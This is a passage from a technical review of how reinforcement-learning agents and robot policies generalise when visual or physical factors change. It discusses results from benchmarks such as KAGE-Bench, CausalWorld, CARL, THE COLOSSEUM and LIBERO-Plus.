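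The mild results are less certain. Each test used 128 episodes, so an agent with a true success rate of 80% would score within about 3.5 points of that most of the time. The highest of five such scores would be about 4 points too high on average, even if the agent did not change between tests. A score of 100% in the training setting cannot be inflated in this way, so the rule of taking the highest score can shrink the gap between the training and changed settings. Differences of a few points, such as 97% versus 98% for the skeleton trained on three pictures, should count as no difference.

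An agent can also succeed in this game without using the pixels. A fixed policy that holds down right and jump for the whole episode succeeds 59% of the time, and the trained agents averaged only 60% when the agent's appearance was changed. However, the trained agents had a much higher average return of −409, compared with about −5,000 for the fixed policy, because holding down jump reduces the return by 10 on every time step. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore want readers to judge success and return together.

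An agent that ignored the picture and followed the fixed policy of running and jumping would succeed more than half the time. On a purple background, the trained agents succeeded 7% of the time, so they were still responding to the picture, but in ways that made them do worse than if they had ignored it.

For the platforms, the evidence is a single pair, cyan in training and red in the test. The published group average carries a standard error of zero, which reflects the fact that there is nothing to average over. Within that pair, the ten agents differed considerably, with a standard error of 8 points around the test rate of 32%. Other colours might do more damage or none. (The benchmark calls this group "layout", but the arrangement of the ledges stays the same.)

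The choice of pairs affects the other averages too. Cherepanov and colleagues first ran a trial over the game's visual settings with the same PPO agent, then picked pairs that showed a range of outcomes, including some easy ones as a check. They warn that the order of the groups is not a universal ranking of difficulty.

### Why cropping the training pictures failed here

Many methods for making agents more robust alter the training pictures at random, a technique known as *data augmentation*. On eight of the hardest pairs, Cherepanov and colleagues tried RAD, which adds such alterations to an ordinary learning algorithm. The version that covered random patches with colour learned the game in every run. It beat plain PPO in the test setting on seven of the eight pairs, though it left large gaps:

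| Change | Plain PPO, test success | RAD with coloured patches, test success |
|---|---|---|
| Seven objects identical to the agent | 6% | 34% |
| Four lights | 4% | 23% |
| Hue shift of 180 degrees | 1% | 3% |
| Cyan platforms turned red | 32% | 4% |

Four methods never learned the game: RAD with random cropping and resizing; CURL, which trains the network to give similar descriptions to different crops of one picture; DrQ, which averages its estimates over randomly shifted pictures; and SVEA, which aims to keep learning stable under heavy augmentation. Each succeeded about 1% of the time even in the training setting, so they have no generalisation gap worth measuring.

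Cherepanov and colleagues blame all four failures on the loss of reliable screen positions. That loss is easy to see with RAD. After a random crop and resize, 20 pixels between the agent and a ledge may stand for a different distance each time, and sometimes the crop leaves the agent out of the picture. The explanation fits DrQ less well, because shifting a whole picture does not change the number of pixels between the agent and the ledge. DrQ, CURL and SVEA also use a different family of learning algorithm from PPO, which could have contributed to their failure.

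Cropping had the opposite effect in an older set of tasks. In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) trained agents to control simulated bodies from camera images. Without any visual changes, soft actor-critic, another common algorithm, reached an average return of 265 on its own and 836 with random cropping. In several of those tasks the camera follows the body, and the agent mainly needs to know the positions of the limbs relative to one another, which a small shift of the picture doesn't change. So the same method can enable learning in one kind of task and prevent it in another, even without any visual changes.

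### Why other benchmarks give other rankings

The earlier experiments on simulated bodies also disagree with KAGE-Bench about which factors matter. Grigsby and Qi (2020), in *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, trained agents on the standard look of six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They then randomised one factor at a time, using 100 different appearances for each, and averaged over five training runs. They named their visually varied version of the suite DeepMind Control Remastered. These are the returns of soft actor-critic with random cropping:

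| Task | Original look | Light | Camera | Body colour | Floor | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 935 | 919 | 873 | 261 | 147 | 119 |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 987 | 963 | 878 | 655 | 565 | 422 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 917 | 873 | 442 | 525 | 470 | 98 |
| Walk on two legs | 919 | 830 | 518 | 551 | 31 | 106 |
| Stand on one leg | 878 | 765 | 195 | 403 | 46 | 40 |
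| Run like a cheetah | 713 | 322 | 259 | 471 | 128 | 311 |

In five of Grigsby and Qi's six tasks, agents kept between 87% and 98% of their return when the lighting changed, which supports their conclusion that all their methods adapt well to such changes. In the sixth, the running cheetah lost more than half of its return. The cheetah coped best with changes in body colour, keeping 66% of its return, but the same factor left the ball-catching agent with only 28%. The ranking of factors therefore changes with the task, even when the learning method and the renderer are the same.

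Lighting looks mild here and disastrous in KAGE-Bench partly because the two benchmarks use the word for different changes. Grigsby and Qi moved a lamp and varied its properties, within limits they chose so that no setting would hide important information. The light effects in KAGE-Bench add bright spots on top of the picture. Many of its filters are also set at or beyond the ends of their ranges: the hue shift is the largest possible, greyscale removes all colour, and the contrast filter multiplies differences by 128. The filter that darkens the edges has strength 10, although a note in the game's settings file gives the expected range as about 0 to 1. Gentler filters might have put this group near the bottom of the table.

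Using tasks from the same suite, Stone and colleagues varied the strength of changes to colour, camera and background, each on its own scale from 0 to 1. They tested agents that had trained without any changes. The best agents lost half their score when colour changes reached 0.6, when camera changes reached 0.2, and before background changes reached 0.1. On this evidence, background changes do the most damage and colour changes the least.

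However, the three dials have no common unit. At 0.6, the colour dial lets each of an object's colour channels move by up to 60% of its range. At 0.2, the camera dial lets the camera swing by up to 18 degrees and stand up to 10% closer or 30% farther away. At 0.1, the background dial blends a video frame into the scene at a tenth of full strength. If Stone and colleagues had made the full camera dial cover a third as much movement, with a swing of 30 degrees instead of 90, agents would have lost half their score at 0.6, as they did with colour. Any ranking of factors therefore depends on a decision about how much change in one is equivalent to a given change in another. One possible solution is to base each factor's range on the place where the agent will work, but the resulting ranking would hold only for that place.

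The extreme sensitivity to backgrounds does not depend on the exact scale of the dial, since even a faint trace of video was enough to hurt performance. It also agrees with Grigsby and Qi's results and the black-background pairs in KAGE-Bench. In all these cases, the agent had trained against one plain, unchanging background. When Stone and colleagues trained agents on video backgrounds instead, performance on new videos improved with more training videos, then levelled off.

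Training can also change which factors do the most harm. A new floor was one of the two worst changes for the ball-catching agent until Grigsby and Qi added random colour changes to its training pictures. Its return on new floors then rose from 147 to 949, almost its score with the original floor. With this colour augmentation, new body colours also did almost no harm, but new backgrounds still cut the agent's return by nearly half.

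Grigsby and Qi also looked for the reason inside the network. They rendered a single latent state with hundreds of different floors and compared the network's internal representations of the pictures, which would ideally be identical. In ordinary agents, the representations varied widely. They were much more consistent after training with pictures passed through random image filters, which had raised the return on new floors about as much as random colours had. The floor then had little or no effect on the part of the network that chooses actions.

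Different methods protect against different factors, as Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *RL-ViGen*, found when they compared eight of them on tasks from indoor navigation to driving:

- PIE-G, which starts from a network already trained on photographs, did best with new appearances and lighting in the navigation task.
- SRM, which removes random fine or coarse detail from training pictures, did best when driving in changed weather and light.
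- SGQN, which trains the agent to concentrate on the pixels that matter for its decision, was almost alone in coping with large camera changes in a task with a robot hand. It did poorly at driving, where the controlled car does not appear in the picture.

No method did best in every test. The results compare combinations of method and task, and are less informative about single factors because most of the difficulty levels in RL-ViGen change several at once. In the tabletop tasks, the easy level changes the background, while the hard level adds moving lights and a new colour for the robot arm. The driving levels vary rain, road wetness and light together. Yuan and colleagues also include new road layouts and new robot arms, which they acknowledge affect more than the picture, so an agent may fail in those tests for reasons unrelated to vision.

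### Do general models cope with altered sprites?

Except for those that used PIE-G, the agents discussed so far learned to process images only from their own task. General vision-language models are first trained on vast collections of images and text, which include many art styles. Three experiments from 2026 change only the appearance of objects to test such models, though each measures something narrower than playing an altered game.

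*Lost in the Grid* (2026) tests a model given extra training in reading the boards of grid puzzles. The researchers redrew the boards with three new sets of sprites (the small images that stand for walls, boxes and the player) and, in the prompt, changed only the sentence that explains what each sprite means. The model located objects correctly 86%, 82% and 92% of the time with the new sprites, against 91% with the sprites from its training, so accuracy fell by at most 9 points. Locating objects is not enough to solve the puzzles, however. The same extra training raised another model's score for locating objects from 17% to 92%, but its success rate in playing rose only from 0.9% to 1.8%, a difference that could be chance.

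In *Thinking in Frames* (2026), replacing the icon that marked a video model's position barely affected how well it navigated mazes. It did much worse on mazes that needed longer paths than any in training, with accuracy of 36% to 42%. However, the icon is a small part of the picture, and KAGE-Bench's agents also coped fairly well with a new character.

Sprites that carry the wrong meaning do more harm. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), a vision-language model watches recordings of a game and picks the moments from which a separate agent should learn. The researchers changed the sprites only in the frames shown to the model, for instance drawing keys as lava or doors as boxes. The agent then learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate, and replacing the sprites with abstract patterns had a similar effect. Since the agent's own view and the rules of the game stayed the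 same, the model must have been choosing less useful moments. It relied on objects having their usual appearance, and unlike the model in *Lost in the Grid*, it was given no new legend for the changed sprites.

Success rates from complete games would be a more direct test, but they need a model that already plays well, because a low score can't fall far when the colours change. *AtariBench* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on unaltered Atari games, and agents trained for a single game still came first in 14 of the 16 games where the researchers could compare them with the models.

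## What happens when physical parameters change?

Unlike a change of colour, a change of gravity, mass, friction or motor strength can alter the best action in a given latent state. It is also harder to see: a photograph of a robot shows the colour of the floor but not the weight of the robot's load. An agent that fails after a physical change may have learned a rule that is wrong in the new setting, or it may have had no way to detect the change.

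### One pendulum under two gravities

In the standard pendulum task, a motor at the pivot has to swing a rod upright and keep it there. Benjamins and colleagues give the equations. If θ is the angle from upright, ω the angular speed and u the motor's torque, then one time step of length Δt later

ω′ = ω + (3g/(2l) · sin θ + 3u/(m·l²)) · Δt

θ′ = θ + ω′ · Δt

where g is gravity, l the rod's length and m its mass. Suppose that l and m are both 1, and that the task is to hold the rod still at a slight lean where sin θ = 0.2, about 11.5 degrees. The two terms in the brackets must then cancel, which requires a torque of −1 when gravity is 10 and −0.5 when it is 5. The table gives the rod's angular acceleration for these two torques and for a compromise.

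| Torque | Acceleration when g = 10 | Acceleration when g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| −0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The rod has the same angle and speed under both gravities, so a policy given only these must apply the same torque in both cases, and no torque is right for both. If the penalty is the squared acceleration, averaged over the two gravities, the compromise torque of −0.75 has a penalty of 0.56, the lowest possible for a single rule, even though it is wrong under both gravities. Either torque that is right for one gravity has a penalty of 1.13.

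An agent can work out gravity from the rod's motion. After one step with a torque of −0.75, the rod has started to fall outwards if gravity is 10 and to rise if it is 5. If the agent remembers its last torque and the change in speed, it can solve the equation for g and use the right torque from the second step on. This does not work when the rod is exactly upright, because sin θ is then zero and gravity has no effect.

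If length and mass are also unknown, a single step is not enough, because the motion depends on two quantities, g/l and m·l². Two steps with different torques can determine both, but not g, l and m separately. For example, doubling gravity and length while dividing the mass by four leaves the motion unchanged. The agent does not need to tell such settings apart, since the same torque is best in each.

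### When one cautious rule is enough

In the pendulum example, an agent can respond to a physical change by following one cautious rule for every value of the factor, receiving the value as an extra input, or inferring it from recent motion.

The cautious rule loses more when the settings conflict more. Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, analyse an agent that must reach a goal whose position it may or may not know. If the possible goals overlap, the agent can head for the shared area and lose little by not knowing the position. If they lie in different directions, it has to visit them in turn, and its average return can be arbitrarily poor. They prove this only for goals, but they expect that with physical factors, too, one rule works when the same action makes progress in every setting.

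In the pendulum example, both gravities require torque in the same direction, so a compromise is tolerable. In another of Beukman and colleagues' tasks, the agent must keep a number x near zero, and its action a changes x at the rate c·a. They trained agents with c set to −5, −1, 1 and 5. An action that moves x towards zero when c is 5 moves it away when c is −5, and agents that were not given c failed to generalise. Most of the designs that were given c did reasonably well.

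### An early comparison of cautious and inferring agents

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues compared ordinary learning algorithms with two designed to handle changing physics. They used six simulated tasks, from CartPole to a one-legged hopping robot, each in three versions. The default version has fixed physics. The random version samples two or three factors from a range around the default, and the extreme version samples them from just outside that range. In the running cheetah task, for example, friction is 0.8 in the default version, 0.5 to 1.1 in the random version, and 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme version.

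They measured success rates because returns are hard to compare across physical settings. A heavier torso changes how much energy a robot uses, which changes its reward, but walking 20 metres counts as success whatever the torso weighs.

The ordinary algorithms were PPO and a related one called A2C. EPOpt, the cautious method, trains mainly on the tenth of episodes with the lowest return. RL² infers: its network has a memory that lasts for two episodes in the same setting. These are the average success rates:

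| Method | Default version | Trained and tested on the random version | Tested outside the training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| A2C with EPOpt | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| A2C with RL² | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| PPO with RL² | 22% | 30% | 21% |

Packer and colleagues conclude that ordinary algorithms generalise better than specialised ones, which is true of most rows in their results, but adding EPOpt to PPO improved all three averages. RL² often failed to learn even the default task, so its low scores are weak evidence about whether inferring the physics works. RL² with A2C did learn the pendulum task, and it succeeded almost always within the random range and 82% of the time outside the training conditions.

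The averages also hide large differences between tasks. A2C scored 100% and 94% in the last two columns on CartPole, whereas PPO on the hopper fell from 86% in the default version to 40% and then 10%. We cannot tell which factor caused the hopper's drop, because the extreme version moves motor power, density and friction out of range together.

### CausalWorld

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) is a robot benchmark that lets experimenters separate such effects by setting each factor individually. It simulates the TriFinger, an open-source robot with three fingers and nine joints. In every task, the robot has to fill a goal shape with blocks, and its score is the share of the shape's volume that they fill. The tasks range in difficulty from pushing one block across the floor to building a large structure. Agents receive either a list of positions and speeds or six pictures,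 three of the scene and three of the goal.

Each factor has two ranges that meet at most at a boundary. Space A is meant for training and space B for tests outside the training range. This is a selection, in metres, kilograms and seconds:

| Factor | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 7 to 10 | 4 to 7 |
| Floor friction | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Block mass | 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.1 |
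| Block width | 0.055 to 0.075 | 0.075 to 0.095 |
| Mass of each part of the robot | 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.1 |
| Brightness of each colour channel | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

A test of block mass alone would draw the mass from B and everything else from A. For each physical factor, the values in B all lie on one side of those in A. A robot that fails in B has trouble with heavier blocks or weaker gravity, but the test doesn't cover lighter blocks or stronger gravity.

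Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents, using three algorithms, four tasks, three training schedules and five seeds. The schedules were:

- the same start and the same goal in every episode
- a new goal position and orientation from A in every episode
- new values from A for all factors in every episode, an extreme form of *domain randomisation*, which means training while factors vary at random

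They then defined 12 evaluation protocols. Each one samples certain factors afresh at the start of every episode and keeps the others at their defaults. The factors are the block's starting pose (its position and orientation), its mass and size, the goal's pose and the floor's friction. Each agent played 200 episodes per protocol, and its score was the share of the goal filled at the last time step. For the pushing task, Ahmed and colleagues comment on three protocols:

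| Training schedule | Default setting (P0) | New starting poses (P4) | New goal poses (P5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing varies | Good | Good | Poor |
| Goals vary | Good | Good | Good |
| Everything varies | No useful skill | No useful skill | No useful skill |

Agents trained from a single starting position could still cope with new ones. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the untrained agent pushing the block all over the arena, which exposes it to many positions during training. Pushing the block does not change its mass or friction, so agents do not meet new values of these in the same way. The researchers do not discuss the protocols that vary mass, size or friction, so these results show more about generalising to new poses than to new physical parameters.

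When everything varied, agents rarely had any success even after 100 million time steps. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the agents needed more training, or that no single policy works for all the sampled values, since the agents did not receive those values. Training agents that do receive them would help decide between the two explanations. No agent could stack two blocks under any schedule, and scores below 0.5 suggest that the agents put only the lower block in place.

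Later studies have reused the benchmark. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the 12 protocols and both spaces. It reports that the robot's fingertip-position control mode is not deterministic, so replaying recorded actions could not verify an intervention in that mode. *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) examines how interventions and the order of training tasks affect skill transfer.

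### When does it help to be told?

Benjamins and colleagues built CARL, a library that adds 145 adjustable factors to about 20 existing environments. Of these factors, 99% affect the dynamics. The researchers trained an agent on the default pendulum, then tested it with one factor at a time multiplied by values from 0.1 to 2.2. The agent coped with new starting angles and speeds but did badly on many values of gravity, rod length, the simulator's time step and the rod's speed limit. The task was hard with a speed limit below 0.7 times the default and abruptly became easier above that. Some extreme settings may be impossible for any agent.

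In CartPole, a general agent trained on 64 pole lengths without being told the length did worse than 64 specialists, one for each length. Its average return was at least 30 points lower, and it completed about 40% fewer episodes. Part of that gap may come from the difficulty of learning 64 versions at once, and part from not knowing the length.

Telling agents the value had mixed effects:

| What varied | Effect of telling the agent |
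|---|---|
| Viscosity, for a walking robot | Faster and steadier learning, with a higher final return |
| Length of the pendulum | No clear difference on average; better on some lengths and much worse on others |
| Pole length and the time between updates, in CartPole | Success with more of the long intervals |
| Pole length and gravity | Much worse than not telling it |

(For the third test, the paper lists pole length and gravity as the agent's extra inputs, so it is uncertain whether the agent received the time between updates.)

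Benjamins and colleagues suspect that in the last test the effects of gravity and pole length cancel out, so the agent did not need the extra inputs. The pendulum equation partly supports this. Gravity's effect on the pole's motion depends only on g/l, so a longer pole under stronger gravity can fall just as fast, but the motor's effect still depends on the length.

That would explain why the inputs did not help, but not why they did harm. An experiment by Beukman and colleagues suggests one possible reason. They gave CartPole agents extra inputs that had nothing to do with the physics and were always 1 in training and 0 in testing. With 20 such inputs, agents that received them alongside the state did badly. A network can learn to treat an input that never changes in training as a constant, and its calculations then go wrong when the input changes. Their own design keeps the state separate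 from the other inputs, which a second network turns into the weights of a small module inside the policy. This design still worked with 100 irrelevant inputs.

Single-factor tests are harder to interpret when the agent receives a physical parameter's value as an input. Changing gravity, for example, then changes both the physics and one of the agent's inputs, and the unfamiliar input alone may cause a failure. An experimenter could separate the two effects by changing gravity while still reporting the old value, and then keeping gravity fixed while reporting a new value.

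### Inside and outside the training range

Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, trained agents on 100 gravity values between 4.9 and 14.7, or 0.5 to 1.5 times the default of 9.8. They then tested the agents on 14 values from 0.98 to 19.6, of which five lie inside the training range, three below it and six above.

The agents were versions of Dreamer, an algorithm that learns to predict the consequences of actions and practises on its own predictions. Dreamer has a memory, so even an agent that does not receive the value may infer it. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches a Dreamer agent trained specifically for that gravity or the nearest available one. These are the scores for a simulated two-legged walker when the agents received numbers instead of pictures:

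| Training | Inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Default gravity only | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Varied gravity, value hidden | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Varied gravity, value added to the observation | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Varied gravity, value supplied to every part of the prediction model | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Varying gravity in training raised the score outside the training range by 0.20, and telling the agent the gravity value added at most another 0.04. When gravity and motor strength both varied, the agent that received neither value did best outside both ranges, scoring 0.76, while the others scored 0.73 and 0.68. The scores are averages of the middle half of the results, so they leave out the worst failures.

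In CartPole, the training pole lengths ran from 0.35 to 0.75 and the test lengths from 0.1 to 1. Outside the training range, agents that did not receive the length scored 0.996 if they received numbers and 0.17 if they saw pictures. Both kinds of agent faced the same physics, so the low score must come from the pictures, in which a very long or short pole also looks unfamiliar. Gravity is not visible in a picture, and agents that saw pictures scored 0.995 outside the training range for gravity. Pole length is therefore a visual factor as well as a physical one, and the visual change caused nearly all of the drop in score in this test.

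### Inferring the value from recent motion

In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) added a small network to an agent. The network condenses up to 20 transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, into two numbers, which the policy receives with the current state. Earlier methods first train such a network to predict the next state and then freeze it. Ndir and colleagues instead train it together with the policy, so that it learns to extract information that helps the policy choose actions.

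The table shows the area under each agent's learning curve, in thousands. A higher value means the agent earned more reward during training.

| Task and factor | Value hidden | Value given | Value inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, length of the time step | 287 | 284 | 286 |
| Pendulum, length | −116 | −81 | −79 |
| Mountain car, engine power | 2 | 1,105 | 511 |
| Four-legged robot, torso mass | 58 | −21 | 62 |

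These results fit the argument about conflicting settings. The mountain car's engine power can be negative, which reverses the effect of the controls, and an agent that did not know the power earned almost no reward. In CartPole, one rule worked for all the training values, and extra information did not improve performance. For the four-legged robot, an agent that inferred the mass did slightly better than one that ignored it, but giving the agent the true mass lowered performance.

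For the tests on new values, Ndir and colleagues set 0 as the score of a random policy and 1 as the score of an agent trained only on the default value. On the four-legged robot, their method scored 1.04 inside the training range and 1.06 outside it, while the older method scored 0.93 and 0.95. A score of 1.06 means that the agent did only slightly better than one that had never trained with a different mass.

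On the pendulum, their method scored 1.01 inside the training range and −0.03 outside it, where it did no better than acting at random. Some of the tests outside the range were probably impossible to do well on. Rod lengths ran from 0.07 to 1.58 in training and from 0.01 to 10 in testing. With the usual mass of 1, gravity of 10 and maximum torque of 2, gravity can accelerate a rod of length 10 by up to 1.5, while the motor can accelerate it by at most 0.06, so no policy could do much to control it. In the mountain car task, where the older method did better on new values, one test setting gives the engine no power.

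At the start of an episode, the agent also has no transitions from which to infer the setting, so it must choose its first action without knowing it. During training it can draw on earlier episodes with the same parameter value. This requires someone to know which episodes share a value, even if the agent never receives that value.

### Learning from very few values

Varying a factor in training requires many versions of the environment, which may take a lot of work to build. Beukman and colleagues trained a four-legged robot on only three torso masses, 5, 35 and 75, and tested it on 200 masses between 0.5 and 100. Their design's average return stayed high no matter how many irrelevant inputs they added, while the average returns of two simpler designs fell. Each average covers masses both inside and outside the training range. They also found that their design overfits when the training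 range is too narrow.

In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) start from a single parameter value and calculate what would have happened at nearby ones. In the pendulum equation, each extra unit of gravity adds 3/(2l) · sin θ · Δt to the next speed, which is 0.015 for the leaning rod with a time step of 0.05 seconds. The method can therefore turn a step recorded at gravity 10 into a training example for gravity 11 by adding 0.015 to the speed and adjusting the angle and reward to match. The calculated next state is exact for changes in gravity, because the equation is linear in g, but only approximate for changes in length. Chapman and colleagues prove that, if the dynamics and rewards are smooth enough, the error in the agent's estimates of future reward grows at most with the square of the distance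 from the training value.

The experiments compared three kinds of training: ordinary training at one parameter value, training with calculated examples for nearby values, and training with examples simulated directly at those values. On a pendulum that must settle at a given lean, both calculated and simulated examples beat ordinary training across the tested gravities, and the calculated examples sometimes worked better than the simulated ones. On a cheetah that must run at a given speed, the calculated examples did about as well as the simulated ones, but ordinary training beat both at target speeds above 2.6.

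The method requires the derivatives of the dynamics and an agent that receives the factor's value. Someone who has the equations can often simulate the system at the new value instead. The method would be more useful where new data are hard to get, such as when they are recorded from a real machine, but Chapman and colleagues leave learning from fixed recordings to future work.

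## Which changes break robot policies learned from demonstrations?

The agents in the physics tests learned by trial and error from a reward. Robots that handle household objects often learn by copying instead. In *imitation learning*, a person or a script steers the robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts a policy until its actions resemble the recorded ones. A common measure of its error over a run of H actions is

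L = (1/H) · Σ |â_h − a_h|,

where a_h is the demonstrated action and â_h the policy's own. This error takes no account of whether the task succeeds, and it covers only the situations in the demonstrations. Unlike the untrained agents in CausalWorld, which pushed their block all over the arena, a competent demonstrator goes straight for the object, so the policy gets little practice at anything else.

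A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the moka pot on the stove", and outputs movements of the arm and gripper. One might expect such broad pretraining to prevent a new tablecloth from affecting the policy's performance.

### Patterned paper on the wall and on the table

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) changed one factor at a time around a real robot with one arm and a head with cameras. The robot had to pick up a named object, such as a drinks can or a bag of crisps, from the top of a cabinet. Its policy, which predates the vision-language-action models, received the instruction and the last six camera images. It had learned from more than 115,000 human demonstrations of 13 skills.

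| Condition | How the researchers changed it | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | | 91.7% |
| New background | Patterned paper on the wall behind the cabinet | 88.9% |
| New lighting | Bright lamps with coloured filters | 83.3% |
| New distractors | Different objects around the target | 80.6% |
| New table texture | Patterned paper on the cabinet top | 52.8% |
| New camera pose | The robot's head turned | 45.8% |

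Xie and colleagues used the same patterned paper on the wall and the cabinet top, so the pattern itself cannot explain why changing the wall was nearly harmless while changing the cabinet top caused a 39-point drop. On the cabinet top, the pattern surrounds the object the robot has to grasp. The policy's demonstrations also included many backgrounds but only three tables and one head orientation.

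The percentages are consistent with 12 trials per setting and two or three settings for each factor. The unchanged score would then be 11 successes out of 12, and the background score 32 out of 36. That is too few trials to reliably order the four rows with the smallest drops, but the drops for table texture and camera pose are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

For a more controlled comparison, Xie and colleagues built Factor World, a simulated benchmark of 19 tasks with 11 adjustable factors. They tested seven of the factors on three of the tasks (moving a block to a goal, moving a block between bins and opening a door). Camera pose and table texture were again among the hard factors, and new object textures were about as hard as new camera positions. The background was the mildest factor on the real robot, but in simulation it did more harm than lighting or distractors.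 Xie and colleagues suggest this is because the real demonstrations varied much more in background than in lighting or distractors.

They left out the starting pose of the arm, on the grounds that a user can usually fix it.

### Colours and clutter in simulation

THE COLOSSEUM is a larger simulated benchmark, with 20 tasks and 14 factors. Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, divide the factors into four groups:

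- the colour, texture and size of the object that the robot handles
- the colour, texture and size of a second object involved in the task, such as the rack for a wine bottle
- the surroundings: light colour, table colour, table texture, wall texture, distractors and camera pose
- the friction and mass of objects

Four models learned from 100 demonstrations of each task with none of these factors changed. The tests also included a fifth, VoxPoser, which needs no training on the tasks. Across the factors, success fell by 30 to 50% relative to the score without changes, which was itself modest. PerAct, one of the better models, completed about a third of its episodes without changes, and for a model at that level the fall amounts to 10 to 17 percentage points. Overall, distractors, the colour of the handled object and the lighting reduced success the most, while changes in size had little effect.

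Which changes hurt a model most depended on how it processes images. R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP take ordinary 2D images, and a new camera pose was among the changes that hurt them most. PerAct and RVT use cameras that also measure depth. PerAct divides a cubic metre of workspace into a million small cells and records whether each is occupied and in what colour. RVT rebuilds the scene as a cloud of points and redraws it from fixed virtual viewpoints. As long as the robot knows its real camera's pose, moving the camera leaves a cup in the same place in both models' reconstructions, so they coped well with new camera poses. Repainting the cup does change the colours in the reconstructions, and both models were sensitive to colour.

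Distractors severely harmed PerAct and RVT but not MVP-MLP. Pumacay and colleagues think this may be because MVP-MLP's image network was trained on millions of real photographs, many of them cluttered. That is plausible, but MVP-MLP also performed worse than the 3D models when nothing had changed, so its performance had less room to drop.

The researchers tested a version of PerAct on a real robot arm after it had learned four tasks from five demonstrations each. Changing the colour of the handled object cut its success by 82.6%, but changing the object's size did not reduce it. They tested only two alternatives for each factor, so other colours might have given a different figure.

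The benchmark provides little evidence about physical factors. R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP could not perform the tasks that involve friction or mass even without changes, so only RVT and PerAct can be compared, and RVT did better. Friction also varied only between 0.75 and 1. Pumacay and colleagues define all their factors as changes that leave the right action for each observation the same. Repainting a table fits this definition, but a heavier object looks the same and may need a firmer push, so changing mass fits only if the robot's motor controller compensates.

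Each model was trained only once, so there is no way to estimate how much results differ between training runs. Those differences could add more error to an average than chance in the test episodes, which adds only about 2 points with 25 episodes in each of 20 tasks.

### Camera angles and starting poses

The next benchmark started from models that seemed to have little left to learn. LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, and several vision-language-action models complete more than 95% of its episodes after training on its demonstrations. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven groups of factors in these tasks:

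- **Camera:** the outside camera moves up to twice as far away, swings around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turns by 2 to 10 degrees.
- **Starting pose:** the arm's joint angles shift by 0.1 to 0.5 (half a radian is about 29 degrees).
- **Layout:** extra objects appear, or the target object is in a new place.
- **Light:** its colour, direction and highlights change, or shadows disappear.
- **Background:** the walls, floor or table have new textures.
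- **Noise:** blur or fog degrades the images.
- **Instructions:** a language model rewords them.

They first generated 14,000 variants and tested ten models on them. They then removed variants that all or most models had solved, balanced the rest across types of change, and published the remaining 10,030 as the benchmark. These are results from the first round, for OpenVLA, two versions of its successor OpenVLA-OFT, and π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence:

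| Factor | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | Average drop over all ten models, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.5% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | |
| Camera | 1.1% | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 62 |
| Starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 60 |
| Noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 40 |
| Layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 30 |
| Light | 4.4% | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 30 |
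| Instructions | 26.8% | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 25 |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 23 |

Changing only the arm's starting pose lowered the scores of all ten models by at least 45 points. The objects, the lighting and the outside camera's position were the same as in training. Camera changes lowered scores more on average, but the drops varied much more between models. π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that encodes actions differently, lost 19 points, while UniVLA lost 91.

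Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. That word fits a 2-degree turn better than a 75-degree move around the table, which may leave one object hidden behind another. Because the average for camera changes combines both, it can't be used to predict how a policy will perform after a small movement, such as when somebody knocks the tripod.

The layout score also combines two factors: adding extra objects and moving the target object. When Fei and colleagues separated them, extra objects reduced success only slightly for five of the models, including π0 and π0-FAST, while moving the target reduced it a great deal. They conclude that the models had learned where the target usually is. In tests with blank instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success on some tasks hardly changed, so it was making little use of the instructions. This is why rewording them appears to have only a mild effect.

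### What a wrist camera protects against

Many robot arms carry a second camera on the wrist, just behind the gripper. OpenVLA-OFT uses one, and Fei and colleagues also trained a version without it. Under new lighting, the version with the wrist camera lost 11 points, and the version without it lost 27. Three other models that use only an outside camera (OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA) lost between 50 and 72 points.

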